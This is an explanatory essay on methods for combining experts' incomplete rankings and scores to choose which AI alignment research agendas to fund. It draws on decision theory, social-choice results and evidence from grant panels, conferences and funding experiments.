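One agenda can be better than another even when the ranges of their estimated values overlap. Interval dominance, a simpler rule that treats agendas as incomparable whenever their ranges overlap, therefore leaves too many unranked. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) gives an example in which a coin has between a 28% and 70% chance of landing heads. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is between 1.12 and 2.8. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value is between 0.93 and 2.78. The ranges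 overlap almost completely, but the first option is better at every probability in the range, since the second only catches up at a 75% chance of heads. A funder who has ranges for two agendas should therefore still ask which is better before leaving them unranked.

### Choosing among what remains

Even if an expert can't rank the options, a funder can rule some of them out. Two rules for doing this are maximality and E-admissibility:

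- **Maximality** rules out an option if some other single option is better under every probability in the set.
- **E-admissibility** rules out an option unless it is the best, or joint best, under at least one probability in the set.

In the example with three agendas, maximality keeps all three. E-admissibility rules out evaluations, because at any probability either interpretability or learning theory is worth at least 0.5. A third rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case, which is evaluations. Given the same beliefs, the three rules therefore permit, forbid and require a grant for evaluations, respectively.

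There is a good argument for E-admissibility here. If value is proportional to money, a funder who splits the money equally between interpretability and learning theory can expect 0.5 whatever the probability, which is more than evaluations offer. Troffaes makes a similar point with lotteries between options, which can beat an option that maximality keeps but never one that is E-admissible. The two rules agree when there are only two options.

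The drawback for a funder is that E-admissibility needs more than a partial ranking. If evaluations were worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the partial ranking would be the same, since the expert still couldn't rank any two of the agendas, but evaluations would become E-admissible because they would be the best choice at 50%. A funder who asked only for comparisons could apply maximality, but would also need the values and probabilities to apply E-admissibility.

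Both rules depend on which probabilities belong in the set. Interpretability would rank above evaluations if the expert in the example had given a range of 41% to 75%, but not if the range were 39% to 75%, and few experts could defend one lower limit over the other. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes this objection to maximality, arguing that no sharp line separates plausible from implausible probability functions, yet the verdict can depend on where someone draws it.

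If an expert's set of probability functions is wide enough, it leaves nothing ranked. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality is in tension with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions matter enormously and we can't predict them. Alignment research also has such effects. Work that makes models safer may also make them more useful and speed up their development. If the set includes one probability function on which the harm from faster development outweighs the benefits of an agenda, the expert can't rank that agenda above doing nothing.

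More evidence normally narrows the set and closes some gaps, but it can't help an expert who starts with a range of 0% to 100%. A probability of 0% or 100% stays fixed unless the evidence contradicts it outright, so the range doesn't shrink. An expert who starts with 10% to 90% can learn. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would move that range to about 50% to 99%. A funder who wants to revisit gaps later should therefore ask experts to exclude 0% and 100% if they honestly can.

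Another difficulty arises when a funder considers grants one at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga raised it with a pair of bets on a coin nobody knows anything about. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so neither can be ranked against refusing it, and a person could refuse both even though taking both always wins 5. Philosophers disagree about whether this discredits imprecise probability, but a funder can avoid the problem by comparing whole sets of grants.

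### Why a confidence cut-off can go in circles

A funder who finds it too strict to require agreement under every probability could instead record A above B whenever an expert is at least 60% sure that A is better. This rule can turn consistent beliefs into an inconsistent ranking.

Suppose an expert thinks the correct order of agendas A, B and C is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB. A comes before B in two of the three orders, so the expert is two-thirds sure that A is better than B. By the same count, the expert is two-thirds sure that B is better than C and two-thirds sure that C is better than A. All three comparisons pass the 60% cut-off, so the funder ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. This is the Condorcet paradox with possible orders in place of voters.

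A higher cut-off prevents cycles. No single order can satisfy every comparison in a cycle, so at least one must be wrong. In a cycle of *n* agendas, the chances of error must therefore add up to at least 100%, and at least one comparison has a chance of error of 1/*n* or more. A cut-off above 1 − 1/*n* therefore rules out cycles. The cut-off must be above 67% for three agendas and above 75% for four. For the 76 areas ranked in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, it would have to be almost 99%.

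Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. An expert who is 80% sure that A beats B and 80% sure that B beats C may be only 60% sure that A beats C. With a 75% cut-off, the funder would record the first two comparisons but not the third, although it follows from them.

Schervish and colleagues note that ranking one option above another only when it has a higher expected value under every probability always produces a consistent partial order. A funder who finds this rule too demanding needs a way to handle cycles in the ranking.

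### Ranking in tiers

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) combines several people's preferences into a ranking of tiers, where only options in different tiers count as compared. It puts all the options in a cycle into the same tier. The user sets a dissent parameter, the largest share of people that any comparison may overrule. This can range from zero, which requires unanimity, to just under one half.

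For a panel of experts, the method works like this:

1. For each pair of agendas, count the experts who don't put A above B. This includes those who prefer B and those who call it a tie.
2. If their share is larger than the dissent parameter, the ranking may not put A above B. Draw an arrow from B to A to record this, and repeat the count in the other direction.
3. If the arrows lead from one agenda to another and back again, directly or through other agendas, put both in the same tier.
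4. Order the tiers so that the arrows between them point downwards.

This method makes as many comparisons as a tiered ranking can without overruling more people than permitted. In an example with five people and four options, everyone prefers A and B to C and D, so requiring unanimity gives two tiers. If the ranking may overrule one person, it has a single winner, and if it may overrule two, it puts all four options in order. A funder can look at all the possible rankings to see how much disagreement each extra comparison hides.

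The method guarantees that if a majority prefers one option to all the others, that option will be alone in the top tier once the dissent parameter is high enough. It also guarantees that if the user treats missing answers as expressing no preference, any comparison in the result will hold whatever the missing answers turn out to be. Adding a new option can erase a comparison between two old ones but can't reverse it.

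Grouping agendas into tiers can erase a preference that all the experts share. Suppose two experts both prefer agenda A to agenda B, and a funder adds agenda C. The first expert considers C as good as A, and the second considers it as good as B. All three agendas then fall into one tier, so the ranking no longer shows that both experts prefer A to B.

Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of data. These are the results with the dissent parameter as high as it can usefully go:

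| Data | Options | People or sources | Pairs left uncompared | Options in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for basketball coach of the year | 7 | 100 | 28.6% | 1 |
| Fans' rankings of seasons of a television show | 39 | 6 | 42.5% | 1 |
| Rankings of US law schools | 20 | 5 | 4.2% | 2 |
| Computer science departments by subfield | 175 | 5 | 95.5% | 1 |
| Preferences for types of sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 0% | 1 |

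Only the sushi data produced a complete order, and on at least one pair that order contradicted the preferences of nearly half the respondents. The Borda count and Kemeny's rule would also have ranked the sushi, but without showing how contentious the result was.

The researchers also tested the rankings by repeatedly removing a random 10% of the individual preferences. None of the comparisons in the selective rankings reversed, whereas 29.5% of the comparisons between law schools reversed under Kemeny's rule, though only 1.6% did under the Borda count. But comparisons in the selective rankings could still disappear. At the highest dissent setting, removing 10% of the preferences left the selective rankings of law schools and sushi with few comparisons or none. Missing data therefore won't often give a funder who relies on this method a wrong answer, but it may leave the agendas unranked.

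### What tiers do to the panel of five

On the hypothetical panel, only experts 4 and 5 ranked learning theory, and both put it first. If the funder treats the missing answers as abstentions, three of the five experts (60%) don't put learning theory above evaluations, and none puts evaluations above learning theory. The dissent parameter has to be below 50%, so the ranking can't put either agenda above the other. The same is true of learning theory and each of the other two agendas.

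Learning theory must therefore share a tier with each of evaluations, oversight and interpretability. Each agenda belongs to only one tier, so all four end up together and none is ranked above another, even though the experts agree completely on how to rank three of them.

Requiring tiers loses the agreed order of three agendas, which an ordinary partial ranking could keep while leaving learning theory unranked. In *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Lehmann use a similar structure to combine beliefs and acknowledge this drawback: a group may agree that *a* is more likely than *c* but disagree about *a* and *b*, and about *b* and *c*, and their representation still treats all three as in conflict. The simplest remedy for this panel is to rank the three agendas that everyone placed and report learning theory separately.

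The survey by O'Brien and colleagues would also end up with all its areas in a single tier, whatever the ratings were. A comparison would need the support of at least 27 of the 53 respondents, and no area had more than 16 raters. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce this result when many answers are missing, and they take it as a warning that the missing answers could overturn any comparison. They are right, but it would be strange for a funder to conclude that the survey contains no information. Respondents chose the categories they knew, so nobody expected most of them to rate any particular area.

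A looser version of the method counts only people who express a strict preference and assumes that the rest defer to them. The researchers used it to combine five people's judgments of whether online conversations were toxic, then trained a model on the results. Measured against the judgments of 118 other people, the model had an average error rate of 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on labels from a version of the Borda count. On the panel of five experts, this version would rank learning theory first because two of them did. It also loses the guarantee about missing answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether experts 1 to 3 would defer to experts 4 and 5.

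### Agendas that could still win

A funder can also consider every possible way of filling the gaps in the experts' rankings. *Voting Procedures with Incomplete Preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) defines a possible winner as an option that wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a necessary winner as one that wins under all of them.

On the panel, experts 1 to 3 could each put learning theory in any of four places, which gives 64 possible completions. Here are the Borda scores when all three choose the same place:

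| Where experts 1 to 3 put learning theory | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | Learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 13 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 13 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Second | 13 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| First | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Evaluations and learning theory are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. Evaluations win outright in 45 of the 64 completions, learning theory wins in 13, and they tie in 6. These counts aren't probabilities, since the experts may be more likely to choose some places than others.

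The funder has two grants to give. Evaluations should get one whatever the missing answers are, because they come first or second in every completion. Interpretability can be ruled out because it always scores below both evaluations and oversight. The other grant goes to learning theory in 57 completions and to oversight in only 4, with 3 ties. Treating unplaced agendas as last gives that grant to oversight, so it relies on one of the few completions in which oversight does better than learning theory.

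The funder can also see from this what to ask next. If any one of the three experts would rank learning theory first or second, it gets the second grant no matter what the other two think, so a short conversation with one expert might be enough to decide that grant.

Longer lists of agendas need more computation. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) showed that, for the Borda count, a computer can find necessary winners quickly, but finding possible winners is NP-hard. A funder comparing a handful of agendas can check every completion of the partial rankings.

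### Who fills the gaps

Critics object that leaving agendas unranked is too convenient for experts. It takes less effort than reading two literatures, and a busy reviewer can describe it as suspended judgment. The funder must still spend the money, so someone on its staff ends up making the comparisons the experts avoided, probably with less knowledge and without writing down the reasons.

Gaps can also give individual experts a veto. Endriss and Grandi identify conditions under which the only possible rules for combining judgments are "oligarchies", where the result contains exactly the comparisons that every member of some fixed group accepts. Any member of that group can keep a comparison out of the result by declining to make it, and could use this to protect a favourite agenda they expect to rank low.

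Requiring experts to compare every pair of agendas may also waste less information. An expert who feels unable to choose may still lean slightly towards the better agenda. If 101 experts each had a 55% chance of being right and made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right about 84% of the time. This argument is weaker for alignment research, where panels are small and experts share many assumptions. Under the same conditions, a majority of a five-person panel would be right 59% of the time.

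Supporters of leaving gaps reply that forcing experts to rank every agenda makes power harder to see without removing it. A complete ranking from the panel of five, for instance, would have concealed the funder's choice of how to treat the missing places. If the published ranking keeps the gap, outsiders can see which decision the funder made and ask why.

The funder can also make it less convenient to leave agendas unranked. It could ask experts to give a reason for each gap, and test a claimed near tie by asking whether a small improvement to one agenda would make them prefer it. It could let experts record a slight preference with low confidence, which keeps the information without presenting it as a firm judgment. The pattern of blanks also gives some evidence about effort, since an expert who skips only unfamiliar agendas is easier to believe than one who skips half the form at random.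 An expert who leaves blanks to protect a favourite is harder to detect, because the agendas experts know best are often the ones they work on.

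## The case for collecting scores and rankings together

A typical respondent to the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated ten research areas on a five-point scale, and so had to give some of them the same score. A tie may mean that the expert thinks two areas are equally good, or that they prefer one by less than a full point. A ranking would show that preference, but not how slight it was.

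Some researchers therefore ask for both. Scores show roughly how good each option is, and rankings separate the options that share a score. Adding a ranking should take little extra time, because reviewers spend most of their time reading and evaluating, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review*. Ranking a long list is tiring, so organisers often ask only for the top few. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues lacked direct comparisons between areas, which they could have obtained by asking each respondent which three of the ten areas to fund first.

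### Grant panels that scored, then ranked

The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for research funders, added a ranking to one of its competitions in 2020. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *A new approach to grant review assessments*. Reviewers discussed each proposal and scored it from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). After AIBS had locked the scores, each reviewer ranked the six proposals they most wanted funded. AIBS chose six because the funder usually supported about three proposals from a panel of this size, and doubling that number would cover proposals just below the cutoff.

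In one panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals, four pairs of proposals had tied average scores. The rankings broke two of the ties, one for 7th and 8th place and the other for 11th and 12th. A third pair stayed tied because half the reviewers preferred each proposal, and the fourth because no reviewer had ranked either one.

Including the rankings didn't change the top three, so a funder with three grants would have made the same choice without them. The rankings were more useful for judging how close the top proposals were, which would matter to a funder with a single grant. When Gallo and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the leading proposal came first 99.7% of the time using scores alone but only 58% of the time using scores and rankings together.

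However, the rankings weren't entirely independent of the scores. Reviewers could see the panel's average scores while choosing their six, which may have drawn them towards the highest-scoring options. Gallo and colleagues don't report what reviewers thought of the extra ranking task, but 10 of the 11 who reviewed the full set completed it.

Two other AIBS panels show how often people contradict themselves, one in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) and the other in *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023).

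| Panel | Reviewers | Proposals | Proposals in at least one top six | Reviewers whose ranking fully matched their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 18 | 13 | None of the 7 who ranked |
| 2021 | 17 | 25 | 14 | 1 |

Ranking the top six of 18 proposals implies 87 pairwise comparisons, 15 among the six and 72 between them and the other twelve. In the 2020 panel, the seven reviewers' rankings contradicted their own scores on 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22 of these pairs. Most reviewers were fairly consistent, but one reversed about a quarter of the comparisons.

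A much larger trial took place at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which received 3,156 applications to one programme between 2014 and 2017. Reviewers graded applications, saw them sorted by score, adjusted the order and broke any ties. Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023) report in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* that 84% of first-stage reviewers had at least one tie to break, and that on average 32% of a reviewer's applications were tied.

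Tamblyn and colleagues also compared reliability, the share of the variation that reflects differences between applications rather than disagreement among their reviewers. At the first stage, which assessed the applicants, it was 0.54 for scores and 0.59 for rankings. At the second stage, which assessed the research plans of those who passed the first, it was 0.25 for scores and 0.38 for rankings. Breaking ties may explain only part of the gain, since rankings also remove differences between harsh and generous reviewers. Higher reliability doesn't show that the rankings picked better research, because reviewers can agree on the wrong application.

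### One quality behind both answers

A funder who has both kinds of answer needs a way to combine them. Pearce and Erosheva's Mallows-Binomial model assumes that each proposal has a single underlying quality, which produces both its scores and its places in the rankings:

1. Each proposal has a quality *p* between 0 (best) and 1 (worst).
2. On a scale from 0 to *M*, a reviewer's score for a proposal behaves like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The average score is therefore *M* × *p*.
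3. Sorting the proposals by *p* gives the panel's consensus order. A reviewer's ranking is a noisy copy of this order, with a probability proportional to e^(−θ*d*), where *d* is the number of pairs the reviewer puts the other way round. A larger θ means closer agreement.
4. A computer finds the values of *p* and θ that make all the scores and rankings together most probable.
5. To measure uncertainty, the analyst draws many random samples of the reviewers, with repeats allowed, and fits the model again each time.

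When a reviewer ranks only some of the proposals, the model treats the rest as worse than the ranked ones but doesn't compare them with each other. Without any scores, the most probable order would be the one Kemeny's rule picks.

Gallo and colleagues give an example with 16 reviewers and three proposals, here called A, B and C. Scores run from 0 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Reviewers | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Ranking |
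|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | B, A, C |
| Average score | 0.81 | 0.44 | 3.00 | |

B has the better average score, but 14 of the 16 reviewers rank A above it, including seven who gave B the better score.

If B comes first in the consensus order, A and B can each have the quality that best fits their scores, 0.20 and 0.11. If A comes first, its *p* can't be larger than B's, so the model's best fit gives both a value in between, 0.16. That makes the scores about a third as probable. But putting A first contradicts only 2 of the reviewers' comparisons, compared with 14 if B is first, which makes the rankings about 44 million times as probable. The model therefore puts A first but estimates that A and B are almost equally good. When Gallo and colleagues resampled the reviewers, A came first every time, compared with 10% of the time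 when they used scores alone.

Gallo and colleagues consider it an advantage that the two reviewers who disliked A didn't change the result. It is an advantage if those two were careless, but they may have been the only ones to notice a serious flaw.

The result also depends on how many steps the scale has. Suppose the reviewers had used a scale from 0 to 100 and given scores of 0, 25 and 75 instead of 0, 1 and 3. Their opinions would be the same, but the model would treat each score as 100 coin tosses instead of 4, which makes it much stronger evidence. The scores would then favour B by more than 500 billion to one, enough to outweigh the rankings and make B win. A funder should therefore check that scores vary about as much as the model predicts. Pearce and Erosheva did this for the 2020 panel, which had a 41-step scale, and found a reasonable match. They suggest a more flexible distribution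 for panels where the match is poor.

The uncertainty estimates are useful near a funding cutoff. If AIBS had six grants for the 18 proposals in that panel, Pearce and Erosheva would fund the four clear leaders and choose the other two from three close candidates, perhaps by lottery. One proposal had a 90% interval from 7th to 17th place because its scores varied widely and one reviewer had ranked it fourth.

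### Reviewers who judge different options

The Mallows-Binomial model suits a panel where everyone considers the same list. On the hypothetical panel of five, three experts left out learning theory, and the model would count it as their last choice if it treated their answers as a top three. Pearce and Erosheva designed a second model that lets each reviewer have a different list. It keeps the coin tosses for scores but replaces the ranking part with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a reviewer ranks A above B with probability

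1 / (1 + e^(−θ(*p*_B − *p*_A)))

If θ is 10, a quality gap of 0.1 means 73% of reviewers would prefer the better option, and a gap of 0.3 means 95% would. The scores help fix the scale, so the quality estimates give some idea of how much better one option is than another, unlike ordinary Bradley-Terry strengths. But unanimous rankings can still push the estimates for two nearly equal options too far apart.

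In simulations with 50 reviewers and 50 papers, the combined model recovered the true order better than average scores did in every setting. It helped most when each paper had few reviews or the scoring scale was coarse, as in most surveys of alignment experts. But the simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the model assumes, and real reviewers may not.

The second model can also sort reviewers into groups with different preferences. It put 16 members of the 2021 panel in one group and the remaining reviewer alone in another, and Pearce and Erosheva suggest that the funder ask why that reviewer's preferences were so unusual. It found eight groups among the 5,000 people in the sushi survey, the largest with only 20% of the respondents. An alignment funder could use such groups to find schools of thought that don't show up in an overall ranking, though a panel of five would be too small for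 this.

Asking for scores as well as rankings doesn't get around Arrow's theorem. *An Arrovian impossibility in combining ranking and evaluation* (Kruger and Sanver, 2021) presents a related result, so a funder who combines the two still has to choose which desirable conditions to give up. The Mallows-Binomial model, like Kemeny's rule, lets a third proposal affect the order of two others. In the second model, adding C to a list doesn't change an individual reviewer's odds of choosing A over B, which Pearce and Erosheva link to Arrow's independence condition. But Arrow's condition applies to the group's order, which C can still affect by changing the estimates of *p*.

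### What conferences found

Large machine-learning conferences have thousands of papers to compare and few reviews of each. In 2016 the organisers of NIPS, now called NeurIPS, asked reviewers to score the papers assigned to them from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity, and then to rank them. The rankings had no effect on which papers the conference accepted, but 2,189 of the 3,242 active reviewers supplied them, which suggests that the task wasn't a great burden.

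*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that when a reviewer scored two papers on the same criterion, the scores were equal more than 30% of the time. Ties were even more common among the better papers, where most of the difficult decisions lie. The rankings agreed with reviewers' median scores on about 90% of pairs.

Reviewers disagreed on which of two papers was better about as often when ranking them as when scoring them. Rankings therefore broke ties but, unlike in the Canadian trial, did not make reviewers agree more. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a score for each criterion and one overall ranking.

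The ICML conference collected both scores and rankings in 2021, but the people deciding on papers had no standard way to use the rankings. Liu and colleagues note that some decision-makers might study the rankings while others ignore them, which would make decisions more arbitrary. Conference software can sort papers by average score but not by a collection of short rankings.

Their solution is to use the rankings to adjust the scores. If a reviewer gives two papers a 7 and prefers the first, the first might become 7.1 and the second 6.9. The method chooses adjusted scores *y* to replace the original scores *z*, and makes this total as small as possible:

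Σ (*y* − the paper's average *y*)² + λ Σ (*y* − *z*)²

The first sum draws each score towards the other reviewers' opinions of the paper, and the second keeps the score close to its original value. No score may move by more than half a point, and each reviewer's adjusted scores must follow that reviewer's ranking. Liu and colleagues choose λ by making the original scores even coarser and seeing which value best recovers the lost detail.

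On reviews from the 2017 ICLR conference, the method made about 30% fewer ordering errors than the better of two simpler methods. That test measures how well the method recovers reviewers' opinions, not whether those opinions are right.

Reviewers can leave pairs uncompared, so an alignment expert could score interpretability and learning theory without having to rank one above the other. But the method assumes that nobody ranks an option above one they scored higher. Nearly every reviewer in the two AIBS panels in the table violated this assumption at least once.

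### When a ranking contradicts the scores

The Mallows-Binomial model treats contradictions as noise. This is reasonable for small slips, such as when a reviewer scores two proposals 2.1 and 2.2 and then ranks them the other way round. It is harder to defend for the reviewer with 22 contradictions, who ranked three proposals with comparatively poor scores in the top six.

A funder can also ask reviewers to explain contradictions between their scores and rankings. Shah and colleagues suggest checking for these automatically during the review. At NIPS they found 55 cases in which a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower, and 349 in which a reviewer ranked a paper with a "fatal flaw" above one without. They think these reviewers either did a poor job or cared about something the four criteria didn't capture. With a panel of ten alignment experts,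 a funder could discuss every serious contradiction in an afternoon. It should ask for the reason before inviting any changes, because an expert who edits the ranking to match the scores removes the information the ranking added.

A reviewer's scores and ranking can disagree and both be correct, because they answer different questions. AIBS asked reviewers to score proposals for scientific merit and then to rank the ones they wanted to see funded. Gallo and colleagues note that scoring often leads reviewers to deduct points for minor weaknesses, even in a project they consider important. A bold proposal with several small faults could therefore get a mediocre score and a high rank. Reviewers in the 2020 panel that Pearce and Erosheva studied also scored openly but ranked in private after the whole discussion, so some may have changed their minds or been more candid when they ranked.

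The same thing could easily happen with research agendas. An expert might give interpretability 9 out of 10 for the quality of its research but rank it third for the next £1 million because it already has plenty of money. A model that gives each agenda a single quality value would combine these two opinions into an estimate that measures neither research quality nor the value of more funding. A funder who plans to combine scores and rankings should therefore use the same criterion for both, such as the value of the next £1 million. If the funder also wants to know about research quality, it can ask for a separate score and leave that score out of the model.

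## Whether experts' numbers tell more than their order

A funder who collects scores as well as rankings assumes that the scores contain information the rankings don't. An expert can always write down a number, so a score alone is little evidence of this. The score must stay about the same when someone asks the question in another way or asks another informed expert. Where the true value is known, the score should also be close to it. Nobody knows the true value of a research agenda, so experiments on research can only test whether answers are consistent. Experiments that test accuracy use simpler tasks with known answers, such as estimating the distance between two cities.

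### Six researchers and fifteen pieces of research

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022) describes an experiment that comes close to ranking research agendas. Sempere asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement seeking the most effective ways to do good, to value 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", Claude Shannon's founding text of information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

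The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders, but their values spanned very different ranges. Fin Moorhouse's highest value was about 126,000 times the lowest, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Gavin Leech's highest was about 4 trillion times the lowest, a range of 12.6 orders of magnitude. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work as twice as valuable as a second, the second as 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third as twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratios imply that the first work is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when Yagudin compared the two directly, the ratio was 33. Leech had tried to be consistent, but for one pair of works, a direct comparison implied a ratio of 10 and a chain of comparisons implied 50,000.

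The app chose pairs in a way that made cycles impossible, so the researchers' orders could not contain similar contradictions. The consistency of each person's order is therefore not evidence, but the agreement between different people's orders is.

Moss (2022) reanalysed the data in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. He treated each answer as the researcher's underlying ratio multiplied by a random error, and estimated how large the errors were. For five of the six researchers, a typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech it was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss left out four unusual answers.

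Errors of this size explain much of Yagudin's contradiction. The chain contains three errors, and the direct comparison contains a fourth. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 2.4, the two results will typically differ by a factor of about 5.7. Yagudin's differed by a factor of 12, which is large but not extraordinary.

The orders held up better than the ratios because the works on Sempere's list differed so much in value. The 15 works spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude, so each was on average 3.5 times as valuable as the next. Someone whose estimate of that ratio is typically off by a factor of 2.4 would still pick the more valuable of two neighboring works about 92% of the time. If one work were only 1.5 times as valuable as the other, that would fall to 68%. Agendas that have already made a funder's shortlist are probably much closer in value, and so harder to put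 in order.

The numbers still had some use. Moss compared the six sets of values on a logarithmic scale and measured their agreement at 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement. His combined estimate made Shannon's work between 44 and 10,740 times as valuable as the reference work, a paper on how measures fail when people use them as targets. That range is far too wide for dividing a budget, but it shows that the gap was large, while a ranking would have shown only that Shannon's work came higher.

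Some of the disagreement may be about what "value" means. Participants weren't sure whether to estimate a work's total value or only how much better off the world was for having it. For example, information theory might have arrived soon anyway, which would make the second figure much smaller. A commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence* by multiplying three guesses: the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Someone who doesn't think these factors multiply could agree with all three guesses and still reach a much smaller gap.

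### Grants valued in two ways

In Sempere's second experiment, six participants, most of them from the first, estimated the value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants. They gave ranges instead of single numbers. They first used the app again. Then they used a second method, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

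In many cases, the two 90% ranges that one person gave for the same grant, one with each method, did not overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value, so if a person's 90% ranges contained the truth 90% of the time, this could happen for at most 20% of grants. Either the ranges were much too narrow or the two methods led people to think about different things. A funder who had used only one method would not have noticed either problem.

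The participants then saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and this time they mostly agreed. On a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100, the narrowest of the six ranges for the first grant on the list was 48 to 90, and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak agreement because the widest range would overlap with almost any other. One participant, whose range started at −16, thought the grant might have done harm.

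The participants' estimates may have converged because they learned from each other. If one person knew that a grant had led to an important hire, the others would have a good reason to raise their estimates when they heard this. Participants may also have moved towards the most confident speaker, or towards the middle to avoid an argument. Sempere considered both explanations and called the convergence a weak, positive sign of accuracy. He added that deferring can improve the estimates if the group correctly identifies who knows most about each grant.

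Sempere also cited the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people can't continue to disagree if they start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current opinion (and knows that the other knows, and so on). Lasting disagreement is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but people who agree didn't necessarily get there rationally, because conformity produces agreement too.

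The change of format may also have helped. For the final estimates, participants divided about 100 units of value among the grants, which some found less painful than comparing pairs. Fixing the total prevents their estimates from differing in overall scale, as they could when participants gave ratios between pairs.

Sempere suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants independently. Matching estimates would make it less likely that the first group had just followed its most persuasive member. But two groups from the same community could make the same mistakes, especially if both read the briefing Sempere had written, which some participants found partly subjective.

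A funder could separate learning from conformity by showing some experts only their colleagues' reasons and others only their colleagues' numbers. If the experts who saw only numbers converged just as much, the reasons probably contributed little to the convergence. Even without this test, the funder should keep the estimates from before the discussion, as the IDEA protocol does, because they show how far apart the experts were without one another's influence.

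### The Deep Funding jury

Deep Funding has collected many more comparisons, though of software rather than research. It is a scheme for dividing money among the open-source projects that Ethereum, a blockchain platform, depends on. Jurors see two projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times as valuable it is. kronosapiens, a volunteer who helped design the process, analysed 611 judgments that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. One group of projects was software that Ethereum uses directly, and the other was the more varied software that those projects depend on.

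| | Used directly by Ethereum | Used by those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 402 | 209 |
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Projects | 35 | 144 |
| Pairs that exactly two jurors judged | 60 | 28 |
| How often those two chose the same project | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per judgment | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 51% to 74% in the first group and from 73% to 96% in the second. If every pair has a right answer and jurors make independent mistakes, the observed rates imply that a juror chose correctly about 76% of the time in the first group and 94% in the second.

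The projects in the first group were all important and similar in quality, while the second group mixed critical software with minor utilities. Established alignment agendas are probably more like the first group, so a funder choosing between them shouldn't expect 89% agreement.

Thinking for longer had no clear effect on how jurors judged similar projects. Among the varied projects, when two jurors judged the same pair, the one who took longer typically gave a smaller multiple, but the two rarely disagreed about which project to choose, so the choice was more stable than the multiple. kronosapiens concluded that organisers should encourage more and faster judgments, but the data contain no correct answers, so there is no way to tell from them whether the fast judgments were as good as the slow ones.

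In *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026), Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reviewed about 650 comparisons from the trial. He found that jurors disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time. The median multiple they gave was 5, but the median ratio between projects was only 1.8 in the set of values that best fitted all the answers together. Niemerg concluded that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of roughly three.

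One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. After the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity received about 25% of the money. Nobody knows whether the juror intended that, because the software didn't show jurors how their answers would affect the funding.

A single answer can matter this much when there are few others to balance it. The trial's 45 projects form 990 pairs, and jurors made less than one comparison per pair on average. Even with ten answers for one pair, an extreme one has a noticeable effect. If nine jurors answer 1.5 and the tenth answers 999, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 2.9, while the median is 1.5 and the ordinary average is over 100.

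The result therefore depends on the formula as well as on the jurors. Gasquez, who took part in the scheme's contests, reports in the critique *Deep Funding* that the choice of formula had a very large effect on the projects' rewards. The trial's formula gave one project 30%, which jurors didn't consider reasonable. Gasquez suggests asking jurors only which project is better. The organisers could then decide in advance how unequal the shares are, for example by giving the second project half as much as the first and the third project a third as much as the first. The jurors' answers would determine which project gets which share.

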